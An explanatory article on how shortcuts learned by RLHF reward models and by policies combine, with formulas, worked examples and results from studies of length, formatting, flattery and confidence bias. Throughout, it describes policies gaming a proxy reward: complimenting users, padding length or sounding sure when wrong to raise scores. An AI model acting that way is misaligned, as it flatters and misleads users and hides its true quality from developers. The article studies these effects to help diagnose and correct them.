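# Do Shortcuts in Reward Models and Shortcuts in Policies Compound or Cancel?

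## Two stages of training and the shortcuts each can take

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. The training has two stages. Developers first train a reward model on the human comparisons to score answers. They then train the policy, which is the language model that users talk to, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

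The reward model and the policy can each learn a shortcut that is easier than quality. If people tend to pick longer answers, a reward model can get many of its training comparisons right by scoring length, and a policy can raise its score by writing more. When both happen, the policy might exaggerate the reward model's bias far beyond what was in the human comparisons, reproduce it at about its original strength, or barely exploit it because another way to get a high score is easier. Which of these happens affects whether the fix belongs in the comparisons, the reward model, or the policy's training.

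### From comparisons to a trained policy

Given the prompt "Why do leaves turn red in autumn?", a model fresh from pretraining on web text may continue with more questions about autumn, so developers first fine-tune it on example questions with good answers. The fine-tuned model, called the base policy, then writes two answers to the prompt. One explains in three sentences that green chlorophyll breaks down and red pigments form. The other gives the same explanation a little less precisely, but opens by telling the user what a great question it is. A labeler picks the second answer because it is friendlier.

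According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for training the policy. Current training methods have many more stages. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer directly, but developers still need a score learned from preferences for questions of style and taste.

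The usual way to get that score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two. With $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeler picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

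where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of one point means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ small on average, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. On the leaf question the loss is 0.31 if the friendly answer scores one point higher than its rival, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

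The loss doesn't include why the labeler preferred an answer, so a reward model can lower it using any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, whether that feature is accuracy or a compliment. Developers commonly go through the comparisons only once because reward models overfit on further passes. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains reward models on a public set of human preferences, gives this reason.

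The policy's training then runs in a loop. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The full objective also contains a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, so it grows when the policy favors answers that the base policy would rarely give. Developers add the penalty because the score is only a proxy reward that stands in for the gold reward, which is what people really want. Past some point the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward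 falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

Lambert derives the exact solution of this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best possible policy multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward ($Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one). Two answers with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities they had under the base policy, and an answer that the base policy would never give stays at zero probability whatever its score. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how fast the factor grows with reward. *RLBFF* tried two values, and 0.01 worked better. If the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, one extra point of reward at that setting offsets the penalty for 100 nats of divergence (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). The best policy can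 then be extremely far from the base policy, and a training run of ordinary length probably stops well short of it.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to apply the same pressure, and it leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 16, the base policy writes sixteen explanations of red leaves and the user sees one. Researchers like to compare other methods with it because its distance from the base policy has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

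Many papers gave the formula as the exact KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely answers, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Best-of-n picks the good answer with probability $1 - 1/2^n$, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap comes from repeats among the n draws. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. The formula is therefore close for a paragraph about leaves, where any exact wording is very improbable, but it can be far off for a one-word answer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound alongside the divergence of the KL-penalized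 optimum, so the two methods can be compared on one scale.

Best-of-n stays fairly close to the base policy on that scale. A thousand draws move it at most 5.9 nats away, a small fraction of what a $\beta$ of 0.01 allows for one point of reward. The gain in score is still large. Beirami and colleagues show that the kept answer can score higher than a fresh draw from the base policy up to n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

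### Why networks take shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. For RLHF, it is enough to define a shortcut more narrowly, as an easy feature that correlates with quality in the training data but is not itself quality, such as complimenting the user on a great question.

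Accuracy also predicts which answer a labeler will pick, but a network may use the compliment instead because networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this tendency clearly. The researchers built artificial datasets in which each of several features predicted the label perfectly. The features differed only in simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the two classes. One cut separated the classes along the simple feature, while the classes lay in five alternating bands along each complex feature. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them across examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there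 were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

Their result most relevant to reward models came from a version of the experiment in which the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always predicted it. The networks used only the simple feature and stayed at about 95% accuracy, so a network can rely on a shortcut even when better predictors are available. Different network designs can also favor the same shortcut. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three very different architectures on images in which color, shape, scale and orientation were equally good cues, and all three relied much more on color than on the others.

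Later work has made the picture less absolute. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression. On their account a network settles on the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A simple rule is cheap to describe. A more accurate rule costs more at the start and less per example, so it takes over once

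$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

In one of their tests, small networks classified colored digits. The color matched the label 75% of the time, and the digit's shape always matched it. The networks relied on color when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. Across all the configurations tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

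The formula is also consistent with the older findings. If both rules are perfect, the denominator is zero and the network never switches to the complex rule, however much data it has. If the simple rule is nearly as good as the complex one, the network needs a lot of data to switch. But more data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. When Marty and colleagues added a complicated watermark that predicted the label better than the shape did, networks trained on enough examples switched from the shape to the watermark.

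A network's architecture also affects which features it relies on. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, both of which predicted the label. Networks with the standard activation function (the fixed nonlinear step inside each unit) did not use the photographs. Networks with an activation function that the researchers had optimized for the purpose relied more on the photographs, although with long enough training they gradually returned to relying on the digits.

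These are all small networks trained on toy problems, so we can't infer a reward model's behavior directly from them. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and pretraining may already have made accuracy a fairly easy feature to use, as Marty and colleagues suggest. On the other hand, human comparisons are noisy and expensive to collect, and a compliment is a very simple feature of text.

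### What counts as a shortcut in each stage

A shortcut in the reward model shows up in its scores. If the explanation of red leaves stays the same and only the compliment is added or removed, the change in score measures how much the reward model relies on compliments.

A shortcut in the policy is the direction of change that most easily raises its score during training. This change need not involve the feature that the reward model relies on most. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 points for a compliment and a full point for getting the pigment chemistry right. If the base policy often compliments users but seldom gets the chemistry right, the early gains may well come from compliments.

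"Easiest" can mean several things. One is availability, or how much the base policy's own answers already vary in the feature. The policy learns from answers that it samples itself, so a feature that never appears in them can't be rewarded. If one answer in ten opens with a compliment, a sample of sixteen includes at least one such answer 81% of the time, compared with 1.6% if only one in a thousand does.

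Gradient updates may also strengthen some changes sooner than others. Lambert explains that the reward arrives once for the whole answer, so an update makes everything in the answer more or less likely together. A compliment uses the same few words on every prompt, so its small bonus reinforces those words thousands of times, while the chemistry that improves an answer about leaves does nothing for the next prompt. Habits that work on every prompt should therefore grow first, which matters if training stops before the optimum. This argument is based only on the mechanism, and testing it would require an experiment that tracks which habits appear first.

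A habit learned on some prompts may also spread to others. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to navigate city streets with instructions such as "north" and "east" and then had to follow "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step on the unfamiliar version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning on examples cut it to 1.3%. The rewards in that experiment were correct, and the skill that spread was useful. A habit of giving compliments that is rewarded on science questions might spread to questions about tax forms in the same way, but the experiment does not establish that.

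Best-of-n involves only availability, because it doesn't update the policy or form a habit in it. If a trained policy produces many more compliments than best-of-n with the same reward model and a similar KL divergence, that suggests the updates or spreading caused the difference.

### Compounding, canceling and passing on

The two biases compound when the policy moves further toward a shortcut than one would expect from the reward model's reliance on it, as measured on preference data. They cancel when the policy moves less than expected, or not at all. When the policy moves about as much as expected, it passes on the reward model's bias without strengthening or weakening it.

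A test needs three measurements: how often the feature appears in the chosen and rejected answers of the preference data; how much the reward model relies on it, measured using pairs of answers that differ only in that feature; and how often it appears in the trained policy's answers, compared with the base policy's rate on the same prompts. For example, suppose compliments open 12% of chosen answers, 8% of rejected answers, and 10% of the base policy's answers. One way to turn reliance into an expected rate is to keep the higher-scoring answer in each preference pair and count how many open with a compliment. If that rate is 13%, a trained policy at 13% has passed the bias on, one at 60% has compounded it, and one still at 10% has canceled it. This rate can mislead if answers with compliments also tend to be better in other ways, but the pairs that differ only in the compliment can reveal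 this.

A study that reports only the policy's 60% compliment rate doesn't show what caused it. The reward model might reward compliments heavily, or it might reward them only a little and they might have been the easiest thing for the policy to change. If the base policy's rate was already 55%, there is little change to explain.

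## How the reward model's bias and the policy's bias combine

We can use the formula for the best possible policy to calculate how much any feature of the answers should change. The change depends on both the reward model's bias, which is how strongly its score correlates with the feature, and the policy's bias, which is how much the feature varies in the base policy's answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do this calculation for any behavior that has a numerical measure. In their notation, the optimum changes each answer's probability by the factor

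$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's answers to the prompt.

In the objective above, $\beta$ was the penalty coefficient. Here $\beta$ is one divided by that coefficient, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization. The coefficient of 0.01 in *RLBFF* becomes a $\beta$ of 100.

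### The covariance rule

Let $g(x,y)$ measure the behavior. It could be the number of words in the answer, or it could be 1 if the answer opens with a compliment and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ under the optimum is its average over the base policy's answers, with each answer weighted by $e^{\beta r}/Z$. Subtracting the base policy's own average leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

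This is Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues. Since $Z$ is positive, a behavior becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's answers to that prompt. The reason those answers score higher doesn't matter. If answers with compliments also have better chemistry, both the compliments and the better chemistry become more common.

The formula is simpler for a yes-or-no behavior such as giving a compliment. Let $p$ be the base policy's rate of compliments, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of answers with and without one. The rate changes by $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$, which multiplies the odds of a compliment by $m_1/m_0$.

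Suppose that a compliment adds 0.3 points to any answer's reward and that complimenting answers are otherwise no better or worse. On the Bradley-Terry scale, labelers would pick the complimenting version of an answer 57% of the time. Optimizing the policy with strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds that it compliments the user by $e^{0.3\beta}$. If the base policy compliments users in 10% of its answers, the rate rises to 13% at $\beta = 1$ and 69% at $\beta = 10$. If it starts at 0.1%, the rate rises to only 0.13% at $\beta = 1$ and 2% at $\beta = 10$. The same reward model and strength of optimization could therefore produce a policy that compliments users in 69% of its answers or one that does so in 2%, depending on the base policy.

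The example also shows compounding that doesn't depend on availability. Two answers that are equally likely under the base policy end up in the ratio 57 to 43 at $\beta = 1$, which matches the labelers' votes, and 95 to 5 at $\beta = 10$. Under strong optimization, the policy almost always gives the answer that only a slight majority of labelers prefer, even if the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly.

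When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the rule reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] \approx \beta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r).$$

For a yes-or-no behavior with base rate $p$, the approximate change in frequency is $\beta\, p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between answers with and without the behavior. With a 10% base rate, $\beta = 1$ and a reward gap of 0.3, the approximation gives a rise of 2.7 percentage points, against an exact rise of 3.0. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, at any $\beta$, the average of $g$ changes with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the covariance of $g$ and $r$ under the policy at that $\beta$. Strong optimization is therefore like many weak steps, and the covariance can change along the way.

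Best-of-n follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which happens with probability $U^{n-1}$, so the behavior changes by

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, U^{\,n-1}\big).$$

With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely as before, while one at the median is almost never selected. This formula is exact if there are no ties, whereas a trained policy only approximates the exponential weighting. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, and no answer can become more than n times as likely, but the exponential weight has no such limit.

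### A worked example with two features

The numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose that every answer has a quality $q$ and an amount $s$ of some shortcut, that both follow a normal distribution under the base policy, and that the reward model's score is $r = 0.8q + 0.4s$. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{\beta r}$ leaves the spreads and the correlation as they were and moves the averages by $\beta \Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the two features and $w$ holds the reward weights. Written out, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_s$ and correlation $\rho$,

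$$\Delta q = \beta\,(0.8\,\sigma_q^2 + 0.4\,\rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_s), \qquad \Delta s = \beta\,(0.4\,\sigma_s^2 + 0.8\,\rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_s).$$

The first term in each formula is the reward model's reliance on the feature times the feature's variance in the base policy's answers, which is its availability. The other term is what the feature gains or loses by going along with the other one. With $\beta = 1$:

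| Base policy's answers | $\sigma_q$ | $\sigma_s$ | $\rho$ | Change in $q$ | Change in $s$ | Proxy gain | Share from $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary mostly in the shortcut | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.90 | 0.520 | 69% |
| Vary mostly in quality | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.016 | 0.646 | 1% |
| Vary mostly in the shortcut, which goes with worse answers | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −0.04 | +0.42 | 0.136 | 124% |
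| Vary mostly in quality, and the shortcut goes with worse answers | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.74 | −0.11 | 0.544 | −8% |

The last column gives the share of the rise in proxy reward that comes from the shortcut. In the first row, $s$ contributes 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 of the 0.52 points gained. This share is a better measure than the change in $s$ because it doesn't depend on the units of $s$. If $s$ is length in hundreds of words, switching to single words turns a change of 0.90 into one of 90, but the reward per unit falls from 0.4 to 0.004, so the contribution is still 0.36 points. The share doesn't measure harm, though. In the first row, quality rises even though the shortcut supplies most of the gain in proxy reward.

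The biases compound if the shortcut's share of the gain in the reward model's score is larger than its share of the variance in those scores on the preference data, and they cancel if it is smaller. Suppose $q$ and $s$ vary equally in the preference data and are unrelated. The shortcut then accounts for 20% of the variance. For the same reward model, the shortcut accounts for 69% of the gain with one base policy and 1% with another, so the biases compound in the first case and cancel in the second. If the base policy wrote the answers in the preference data, $q$ and $s$ would have the same spreads there as in the policy's own answers, and this source of compounding would disappear.

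In the third row, the score rises by 0.136 while quality falls by 0.04, although the reward model gives quality twice the weight of the shortcut. The shortcut varies three times as much as quality, so choosing higher-scoring answers mostly means choosing answers with more of the shortcut, and those tend to be worse. With these weights and spreads, quality falls whenever the correlation between quality and the shortcut is below −0.67. In the fourth row, the policy moves away from a shortcut the reward model rewards, because the best answers contain little of it.

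A feature's growth in the policy doesn't prove that the reward model relies on it. If the correlation in the first row were +0.8 and the reward model ignored the shortcut, $s$ would still rise by 0.48 because it is correlated with quality.

Researchers can't observe $q$ and $s$ directly in real experiments, but they can compare the proxy reward with a gold reward. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward, standardized both rewards on the same reference answers, and computed one minus the ratio of the gold gain to the proxy gain. In policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain had no counterpart in gold reward. Agreement with users' wrong suggestions didn't grow, which also fits the covariance rule, since neither reward model scored it much higher or lower than disagreement.

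The normal distribution makes every change proportional to $\beta$, so the shares are the same at any strength of optimization, and quality either rises forever or falls from the start. But in one of the runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, the unbacked part of the gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The relevant covariances must change during training to produce a pattern like this, or the usual overoptimization curve, in which gold reward first rises and then falls.

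### Rare, very high scores

A small number of answers with very high scores can change a covariance. Suppose that half of the base policy's answers open with a compliment and that these all score 1. Of the plain answers, 99% score 0, and the other 1% are exceptionally clear and score 5. Complimenting answers score far higher on average, so weak optimization favors them. But their weight grows as $e^{\beta}$, while the weight of the exceptionally clear answers grows as $e^{5\beta}$, so the clear answers eventually outweigh the complimenting ones despite being rare. The share of answers that open with a compliment rises from 50% to 60% at $\beta = 0.5$, then falls to 52% at $\beta = 1$ and 3% at $\beta = 2$.

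The example follows one by Shapira and colleagues, who use it to show that the average reward gap doesn't determine whether strong optimization makes a behavior more or less common. The example also works in reverse. If compliments usually lower the score but a few complimentary answers score extremely well, weak optimization reduces compliments and strong optimization increases them.

The effect also reverses under best-of-n sampling, but later. The share of selected answers with compliments reaches 92% at n = 16, because a sample of sixteen rarely includes one of the exceptional answers. It falls to 28% at n = 256 and to under 1% at n = 1,000. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so these figures would be the same if the exceptional answers scored 500 instead of 5. Because the reversal comes later, an experiment that tests a reward model with best-of-16 could find the opposite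 effect from a full training run, even if both results are correct.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model proxy reward as true quality plus an error and study what happens when the errors produce extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$. They prove that if the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. Such a policy almost always acts like the base policy but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score.

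For instance, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.15 nats. A policy that gives answers scoring above 100,000 in one case out of 10,000 also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0024 nats. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the divergence would be about 10 nats for either policy. If the error causes the heavy tail and true quality has a light one, a policy this close to the base policy is hardly better than the base policy. The covariance rule doesn't apply here because $Z$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$, so the optimum it describes doesn't exist.

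The outlook is better with light tails, but only under a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. The first row of the table is an example. In the third row, the shortcut is correlated with worse answers, so quality and error are not independent, and quality falls even though all the tails are light.

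Selecting for higher scores can fail to keep raising quality even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between -1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, so picking ever higher scores can't push the average quality of the selected answers above 1.

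Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail their scores have. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise average reward by less than 0.03 points, a very small gain for about 13 nats of KL divergence.

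This is decent evidence against heavy-tailed errors in those two models, though a search can't cover every possible text and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that ordinary overoptimization comes from dependence between error and quality instead. If so, the third row of the table describes it better than their theorem about heavy tails.

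### How well the rule predicts real training

The covariance rule should describe a trained policy at least early in training, even though the policy never quite reaches the optimum. A small update that raises the probability of high-scoring answers changes the average of $g$ by roughly the step size times the covariance of $g$ and $r$. The same covariance determines the change at the optimum when optimization is weak, with a different multiplier.

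Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They retrained a reward model to produce eight versions that scored headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources higher or lower than the original did. Before training any policy on these versions, they sampled answers from six partly trained policies and calculated how each feature covaried with the change in reward. They then trained policies on the altered versions for 200 steps, with an unaltered reward model as a control.

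The researchers excluded two of the eight versions, under a rule they had set in advance, because many answers grew long enough to hit the length limit. For the other six, the covariances correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes where the forecast was consistent across the starting policies. They also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length.

The researchers also tried the formula from the worked example, which multiplies a covariance matrix by reward weights. They measured each weight by deleting a feature from an answer and recording the drop in score. The formula explained only 50%, and nearly all of the shortfall was in length, where it explained 7%, compared with 84% for the full covariance. Longer answers that contained formatting had also gained in score, and a list of deletable features doesn't capture that gain.

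The reward model's reliance on one feature also depended on which others were present. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting both lowered it by 0.49. Measuring reliance one feature at a time can therefore badly underestimate how much a policy stands to gain. When the reward model's full scores are available, it is safer to compute the covariance from them.

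The size of the changes also shows how far training was from the optimum. With a penalty coefficient of 0.005, the multiplier at the optimum would be 200, but the fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49. In two versions that lowered the score for headers, the policy had cut its headers by two to three times as much as forecast by the end of training.

Forecasts of harm stayed accurate for less time than forecasts of features. Over steps 20 to 30, the same method ranked the six versions almost perfectly by how much they changed the gap between proxy and gold reward, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the ranking had largely reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. The correlation didn't reverse for three reward models trained on more data or a different base model, so the reversal may be limited to certain kinds of edits. All these results come from policies with 1.7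 billion parameters, and larger ones could behave differently.

The covariance rule leaves out which habits gradient updates strengthen first. It also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution of answers, which no real network can. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) trained 20 copies of a small language model, each on a different reward, such as formality or vocabulary diversity. The resulting changes in answer probabilities varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. If a reward model separates two features that the policy can only change together, the policy could pick up a shortcut that the rule wouldn't predict.

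Finally, the rule leaves out how training on one prompt affects answers to others. The optimum treats every prompt as a separate problem, so the covariance has to be computed across answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. If a reward model gives high scores to all answers about cooking, and those answers are long, that alone doesn't push the policy to write more, because the policy doesn't choose the question. But a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others where the reward model gives it no bonus and the rule predicts no change.

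## Length and style, from reward model to policy

Researchers have followed length and formatting from reward model to policy more closely than any other shortcuts. Both are easy to count, and a base policy's answers nearly always differ in length, so the policy can start writing longer answers from the first steps of training. The most detailed evidence on policies dates from 2023 and 2024, when some reward models favored length much more strongly than several current ones do.

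### What current reward models reward

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models rely on style by varying an answer's style without changing its correctness. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote one correct and one incorrect answer, and each answer came in three versions: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting. The reward model has to score the correct answer higher. In the Easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, and in the Hard comparisons the incorrect one does.

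A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on the Easy and Hard comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score in 2024, chose the correct answer in 89.0% of the Easy comparisons. In the Hard ones, where style favored the wrong answer, it chose correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Reward models trained on public data can still show this gap. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained one from Gemma 2 9B that scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard. They then estimated each training pair's susceptibility, which is how much giving the pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on Easy and Hard comparisons. They used these estimates to reweight the pairs to improve Hard at the expense of Easy, and trained the reward model again. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 points on Easy.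 Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the new model relied less on style but was no better overall at recognizing correct answers. The same human comparisons can therefore produce reward models that rely on style to quite different degrees, depending on how the pairs are weighted.

Size alone doesn't remove the problem. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which led the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2025. It scored 92.8% on Easy and 52.4% on Hard. They also split RewardBench's own answer pairs by whether the preferred answer had more or less of a feature, such as length or exclamation marks. FsfairX, a smaller reward model built on Llama 3, was right 95.1% of the time when the preferred answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. It was right 90.8% of the time when the preferred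 answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer.

A third model, the 2-billion-parameter GRM, had almost no length gap on RewardBench (89.9% and 89.3%), yet its accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 86.7% on Easy to 45.7% on Hard. The answers in a RewardBench pair can differ in many ways besides length, and a large difference in quality can hide a reward model's reliance on style. RM-Bench also varies formatting, not just length. A biased reward model can therefore look unbiased on a single benchmark.

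Newer reward models can also err in the opposite direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent models and one from 2023 based on the language model DeBERTa. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each of a set of grade-school math problems 100 times, then kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then rewrote the correct solutions more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewrite.

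| Reward model | Correct solution chosen, original | Correct solution chosen, verbose | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer hedges (points) | Length-score correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | +0.17 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | +0.09 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | +0.07 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | +0.13 |
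| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | −0.06 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was much longer. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

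The last column comes from a different test, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts. On those prompts, the three Skywork models scored longer answers slightly higher, although they had penalized verbose math solutions. A reward model's length bias may therefore depend on the kind of question.

The fourth column shows a larger and more consistent bias, against admitting uncertainty. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to more than 27,000 multiple-choice questions. With this hedge, the five reward models scored the correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one less often, by 23 points on average. They also usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, so a policy could raise its score by sounding sure whether or not it was right.

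A few results from very small samples suggest that some reward models penalize confidence instead. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared pairs of answers and found that an earlier Skywork model, v0.2, penalized length, confidence and formatting, while another reward model, ArmoRM, rewarded confidence and formatting. The length result comes from three pairs, and the confidence and formatting results come from two pairs each. Nadaf warns that effect sizes from so few pairs are unstable.

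Other evidence also conflicts with that result. When Nadaf shifted the Skywork model's internal activations in a direction associated with verbosity, its score rose. The Gemma reward model with the 45-point gap between Easy and Hard was trained on the v0.2 version of Skywork's preference data, so training on that data doesn't seem to make a model penalize formatting. Fein and colleagues' evidence that newer models penalize verbose math solutions is much stronger.

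Reward models can also respond to styles that are harder to measure. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with the answer's reward. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that were more characteristic of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Across all ten language models, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. These correlations could partly reflect real differences in quality, because some of the language models write better answers than others.

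### How much of the link with length is legitimate

A correlation between length and reward does not prove that a reward model has learned a shortcut. An explanation of why leaves turn red may be longer because it covers how the red pigments form, or because it repeats itself. A labeler who values the extra explanation will tend to choose longer answers, and a reward model that learned this preference perfectly would also score longer answers higher on average.

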